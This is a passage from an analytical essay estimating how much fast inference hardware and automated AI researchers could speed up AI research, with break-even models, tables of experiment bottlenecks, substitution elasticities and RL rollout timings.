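| 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

At a λ of 0.5, the rule is that k has to be larger than c. For a customer who rents the service, c is the price multiple. GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast costs six times as much per token for up to eight times the speed, so the break-even λ is 0.54 if the whole speedup carries over to the task. Most estimates of λ for large groups are close to the values in the first two rows, so neither choice is clearly right for work that is mainly thinking and writing. For agents that spend most of their time on builds and tests, shown in the last row, faster tokens are a poor purchase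 at almost any plausible λ.

The argument for speed also depends on the size of the fleet, and it is strongest for the companies with the most computing power. On the 750 megawatts in OpenAI's contract, an operator could run about 55,000 long streams on wafers or 14 million on GPUs. Finding separate, useful work for 14 million researchers is much harder than for 55,000, so λ over that range is probably well below its value for an ordinary laboratory. A small team choosing between 70 slow copies and one fast one has less reason to choose speed, since 70 researchers can usually divide up a project.

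Forethought's α changes the size of a gain or loss but not the break-even point. If half of progress depends on experiments, the 1.7-fold gain shrinks to 1.3-fold, and the drop to 0.5 becomes a drop to 0.7.

### Ability, coordination and growth

The model treats every copy as equally able, but the fastest service may run a smaller and weaker AI model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. It is hard for more speed or more copies to make up for poor judgement.

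*TasteVal* (2026) suggests that this judgement improves quickly as AI systems become more capable. It measures experimental research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, in AI systems and human experts. It estimates that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, is very sensitive to this number. Better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 51% of the model's simulations under an earlier assumption of about 8 points, and in 88% with 4.6. This calculation relies on assumptions about the parts of research taste that *TasteVal* did not measure. If the estimate is right, a company should be reluctant to give up any ability for speed, because better taste gets more out of each experiment, while extra copies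 only add labour.

The estimates of λ are also based on human researchers, and AI copies may divide work better or worse than people do. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, which would favour cheap copies. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, so their shared blind spots may well outweigh these advantages. Developers could later train copies to think differently from one another.

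A faster chip also raises the pace of research only once. In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), efficiency improvements act like population growth because they let the same hardware run more automated researchers. Without efficiency improvements, the research population stays fixed, and capability improvements alone cannot keep growth exponential. A company that multiplies its speed by 5.6 therefore still needs a growing research workforce, in numbers or in some equivalent form, to keep up the new pace as ideas get harder to find.

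### Mixing fast and cheap copies

The break-even model compares a fleet of only fast copies with one of only slow copies, but a company can run both. It can use fast chips for work that others are waiting for and cheap ones for everything else. Others are often waiting for a decision on the next round of experiments, and when a training run crashes, thousands of GPUs stand idle while an agent looks for the cause. Slow copies can usually read papers, write tests and try variants of an idea in parallel.

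Suppose a lead agent has to write 100,000 tokens of analysis before its team can start writing another 100 million tokens, which the team can divide freely. The budget covers either 1,000 cheap streams at 50 tokens per second or a smaller number of fast streams at 700 tokens per second, which each cost 70 times as much.

| Fleet | Lead agent | Team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cheap streams | 33 min | 33 min | 67 min |
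| 14 fast streams | 2 min | 170 min | 172 min |
| 1 fast and 930 cheap streams | 2 min | 36 min | 38 min |

For the same money, the cheap fleet takes about 1.75 times as long as the mixed fleet, and the fast fleet takes 4.5 times as long. Replacing 7% of the cheap streams with a fast one removes nearly all of the half-hour the team spent idle. The fast stream is busy for only 2 of the 38 minutes, so about 15 such projects could take turns using it and share its cost.

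The gain is smaller if the cheap streams can work on other projects while they wait. The company then loses little output to the delay, although this project still takes 67 minutes. The gain also depends on how much of the work is sequential. If the lead agent had only 5,000 tokens to write, a fast stream would save about a minute and a half at the start, but the team's later work would take two and a half minutes longer.

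A fast lead agent can also become a bottleneck because of how much it has to read. If 1,000 team members each send back a 1,000-token report, the lead has to read a million tokens before it can plan the next round. That would fill the context window of many models, so other agents would have to condense the reports first, which adds another sequential step.

Buying a mixture is easier than building one. An OpenAI customer can already choose a tier for each task. A company with its own machines has to buy a whole installation, which for Kimi K3 means 59 wafers. It also needs enough urgent work to keep at least 190 long streams busy, or each fast stream would cost much more than in the example.

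## How waiting for experiments limits fast researchers

An AI researcher chooses a question, writes the code, starts a training run and waits for the result before deciding what to try next. A fast inference chip shortens the time an automated researcher spends thinking, but the training run takes as long as before.

Suppose each research cycle takes 2 hours of thinking and 8 hours of running experiments. If the researcher thinks 14 times as fast, the thinking takes 9 minutes and the cycle falls from 10 hours to about 8.1, a speedup of only 1.2 times. By Amdahl's law, even instant thinking would speed up the cycle only 1.25 times. The gain is much larger when experiments are short.

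| Thinking | Computing | Cycle when thinking is 14 times as fast | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 8.1 hours | 1.2× |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 5.4 hours | 1.9× |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.9× |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 7.0× |

While waiting for an experiment to finish, the researcher can plan others or start several at once, as long as there are free GPUs to run them. But if a company's GPUs are already busy day and night, faster thinking only makes the queue longer. Progress then depends on how long each experiment takes and on the company's experiment compute, its total computing power for experiments.

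### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had replaced the staff. In this scenario, the copies had their own chips, and experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

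The table gives their estimates. The last three columns show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the copies made that one improvement.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3× over 30 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
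| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× over 3 years' worth, about 3× over 10 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3× over 3 years' worth, 5–10× over 10 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

All five expected much less than the 900-fold increase in labour, and less than the thirtyfold increase in speed. They agreed on little else. These are guesses about a hypothetical company by five people whom the interviewers knew professionally, but they suggest that people who run such experiments expect to spend a lot of time waiting for them, even with unlimited help.

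### How far labour can replace computing power

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of computing power with enough extra labour. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, and if it is 0, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this number from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as we would expect if they could easily use it in place of people. This gives an elasticity of 2.58.

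But AI models also grew, so a useful experiment needed more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero.

Both estimates rest on 27 observations, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing the company used to train its models. This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

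The next table applies their equation to a fourteenfold increase in labour with fixed experiment compute. It gives the two inputs equal weight and ignores losses from dividing up the work. The figure of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI has used this figure as a rough guide but said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

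| Elasticity | Research effort with 14 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (total computing power) | 6.1× | no limit |
| 1 | 3.7× | no limit |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 2.6× | 5.0× |
| 0 (large experiments) | 1× | 1× |

Some forecasters leave labour out completely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computing power, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. They assume this relationship rather than inferring it from data.

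Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a middle position. It proposes that algorithmic progress is proportional to

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

and regards exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 as plausible. "Speed" here applies to everything an employee does, so the end-to-end speedups of agents are the right numbers to use. A speedup of 5.6, as in Cerebras's test on professional tasks, would make algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast. The 1.6 estimated for everyday coding would make it 1.3 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster labour doesn't affect, so overall progress would be 2.1 and 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate of about 1.15 for a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering alone.

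These gains are larger than those from the cycle of 2 hours of thinking and 8 hours of experiments, where even instant thinking gives only a 1.25x speedup. That cycle assumes that a fast researcher runs the same experiments as a slow one, while the formula implicitly allows the researcher to change them.

### Getting more from each experiment

A fast researcher could run smaller experiments. An experiment that takes 2 hours of thinking and 10 minutes of computing speeds up sevenfold with faster thinking, and it also uses less of the company's computing power. According to the researchers Forethought interviewed, small experiments already take longer to code than to run, so fast coders could do many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale, and a company that tested ideas only on small models would miss them. One interviewee gave the example of training from human feedback,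 which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Choosing better experiments would help whatever their size. One interviewee thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could help a lot. Another replied that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Results from current AI systems give little support to the optimistic view. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Faster token generation alone would not have given those agents better ideas.

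Stopping bad runs early frees GPUs for other work. If 3 out of 10 eight-hour runs will fail and an agent stops each of those after an hour, the ten take 59 hours instead of 80, and the company can run about a third more experiments. Agents seem fairly good at this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that they succeed at 79% of such checks. But an agent at ordinary speed could also check a run every few minutes, so this gain comes mostly from automation and very little from fast chips.

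The interviewees' estimates of the gain from avoiding bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, perhaps partly because they defined bugs differently. Some counted an experiment as a bug if it answered a misguided question. Large runs lose little time to ordinary coding errors because researchers test the code at small scale first.

More efficient code shortens the computing time. In the original cycle, making the training code twice as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 6, a bigger gain than thinking 14 times as fast. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up some training code, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A fiftyfold gain is possible only if the original code uses the hardware badly, and companies have already tuned the code for their largest runs. OpenAI's agents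 also fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, according to Udinmwen. The gains are therefore likely to be largest in new, experimental code that nobody has had time to optimise.

### What Anthropic's acceleration suggests

Anthropic's recent progress gives a rough test of these arguments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses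 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of these findings.

Doubling the pace of progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 times because ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

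Under Redwood Research's formula, a twelvefold speedup would make algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast, not 2 to 3 times. The difference may be because the staff overestimate their speed, because the ideas are harder, or because experiments limit progress more than the formula assumes.

Anthropic may also have avoided the limit by buying more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic did so, labour accounts for only 55% of the joint effect under the formula, and AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers this increase from incentives, not from Anthropic's accounts. If it happened, METR's failure to see a bottleneck is only weak evidence that fast researchers can manage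 with the GPUs they have.

None of this evidence separates the effects of faster token generation from those of better models. But it counts against the extreme view that labour hardly matters, and against the prediction in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI would bring no obvious acceleration because research is messy and companies are short of computing power.

Waiting for experiments also limits how explosive progress can become over a longer period. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes. If the first cycle took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. If every cycle had to take at least a month, for example, at most 48 would fit, and growth in the paper's model could be extremely fast but never infinite. Faster thinking shortens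 each cycle, but the training runs and tests still required set a minimum length.

### Experiments that consist of generating text

Fast decode can directly shorten some experiments, but it doesn't speed up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Because that text is known in advance, the hardware processes many tokens in parallel, as in prefill.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts a batch of tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour what worked before the updated model attempts the next batch. Each attempt is ordinary model output, generated one token at a time, and may run to tens of thousands of tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating one batch typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, mainly because of limited HBM bandwidth.

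Several teams have measured the share of training time spent on generation. The table also includes measurements from Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues' *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SRT* (2026), *BatchGen* (2026) and *TAILROLL* (2026). The last column uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster training would be if generation were 14 times as fast.

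| Source | Share of time spent generating | Speedup of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, own tests | 49–58% | 1.8–2.2× |
| *TAILROLL*, mathematics, long answers | 62% | 2.4× |
| *EfficientRollout*, 7-billion-parameter model | 58–71% | 2.2–2.9× |
| *SRT*, average of four algorithms | 65% | 2.5× |
| *BatchGen* | 60–80% | 2.3–3.9× |
| Gholipour and colleagues, earlier studies of long outputs | over 90% | over 6× |

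If the 8 hours of computing in the original cycle were a reinforcement learning run that spent 65% of its time generating, making both the thinking and the generation 14 times faster would cut the cycle from 10 hours to 3.3. The cycle would be three times as fast, compared with 1.2 times as fast for a pretraining experiment.

This is optimistic, because a training run needs a whole batch of attempts at high speed. *BatchGen* puts typical batches at 256 to 1,024 attempts. The 59 wafers that hold Kimi K3 have room for up to 950 short streams, so one installation could handle many of the batch sizes in that range, but at a much higher cost per token than GPUs.

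A cheaper option is to use fast chips only for the attempts that take longest. *EfficientRollout* describes a run in which 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last few took until 88 seconds, leaving most of the GPUs' capacity idle. If fast chips took over after 30 seconds and generated the remaining tokens 5 times as fast, the batch would finish in about 42 seconds. (The speedup here is less than 14 because GPUs with few streams left are already near their top speed.) If generation takes 64% of a training step, which is the average, each step would become about 1.5 times as fast, with the fast chips serving only 1% of the attempts.

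The weights change after every training step, so the fast chips would have to reload them each time. Refilling a Cerebras wafer takes only 0.3 seconds if the data arrive at the full speed of its links. Numerical differences are a harder problem. Gholipour and colleagues warn that generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical weights, which silently distorts the updates. Using two kinds of chip with different number formats could make this worse.

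Many companies also let generation and training overlap, so neither has to wait for the other. SemiAnalysis describes such a system as a queue that the generator fills and the trainer empties. Faster generation saves time only until the trainer can no longer keep up. The model also trains on attempts by slightly outdated versions of itself, so faster generation may improve the training data even when it saves no time.

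As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published results from a reinforcement learning run that used Cerebras or Groq hardware to generate the attempts. The clearest public example of a shorter experiment is Cerebras's 11-hour run of Humanity's Last Exam, which is an evaluation. Evaluations suit fast chips because they consist mostly of generating answers and involve no weight updates.

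### From overnight batches to several rounds a day

OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning. When OpenAI introduced Ultrafast in August 2026, it said it saw this loop "tightening to support multiple iterations during the workday". It also suggested that customers could turn overnight research into an interactive session.

This describes an expectation and some early use by OpenAI staff, not a measured gain in research output. OpenAI did not say how many rounds its researchers completed, what the experiments were or whether they led to more discoveries. Ultrafast could shorten an overnight batch of evaluations or searches through data, but not an overnight pretraining run.

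Part of the gain may not require fast chips. If an 8-hour run starts at 6 p.m., it ends at 2 a.m., and no one reads the results until someone arrives at 9. An agent running at ordinary speed could read them at once and start the next run before 3 a.m.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers because research has many other bottlenecks.

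### Chips for thinking or for experiments

A company that buys fast inference chips has less money and power left for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this to an extreme, concluding that unless an AI researcher has better ideas than the best human, the company should run no copies of it and use all the chips to test the humans' ideas. That would be right if people already had more good, ready-to-run experiments than the chips could handle, but it leaves out the value of an AI that writes the code, finds the bugs and prevents wasted runs.

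Larger laboratories would give up a smaller share of their GPUs to buy wafers. By the earlier estimate, 59 wafers for Kimi K3 cost as much as about 940 GPUs. A laboratory with 10,000 GPUs for experiments would give up 9% of them. By Redwood Research's formula, it would benefit if the wafers raised the effective speed of its labour by more than about 8%. A laboratory with 2,000 GPUs would give up almost half of them and need a gain of nearly 70%. If the exponent for labour in the formula is only 0.3, the large laboratory would need a gain of 26%, and the small one would need to multiply the effective speed of its labour by more than four.

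The most direct conflict is over power, because a data centre can use each megawatt only once. The 750 megawatts that OpenAI has agreed to buy from Cerebras could run about 208,000 Rubin GPUs. Adding that much power is also slow. Epoch AI notes that data centres of more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to take four or five.

The chips themselves compete less, because LPUs and Cerebras's wafers use neither the 3-nanometre process nor the HBM that limit the supply of Rubin GPUs. The wafers do share TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes with NVIDIA's older H100 and Blackwell GPUs. The 290 installations that 750 megawatts could power would take about 17,000 wafers, enough to make the processor dies for roughly 500,000 Blackwell GPUs before discarding faulty ones. NVIDIA would still need HBM to finish those GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a major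 upgrade to factory capacity takes about two years.

Cerebras systems compete with GPUs for some of the same memory supply, even though they use no HBM. Each CS-3 comes with 6 TB of ordinary server memory, so 59 of them need 354 TB. The 940 GPUs that cost the same have 271 TB of HBM, plus the ordinary memory in their servers. HBM and ordinary server memory are both DRAM and come from the same few manufacturers, although HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte. The overlap will grow if Cerebras stacks DRAM on its wafers as planned, because its inference chips will then also need large amounts of memory silicon.
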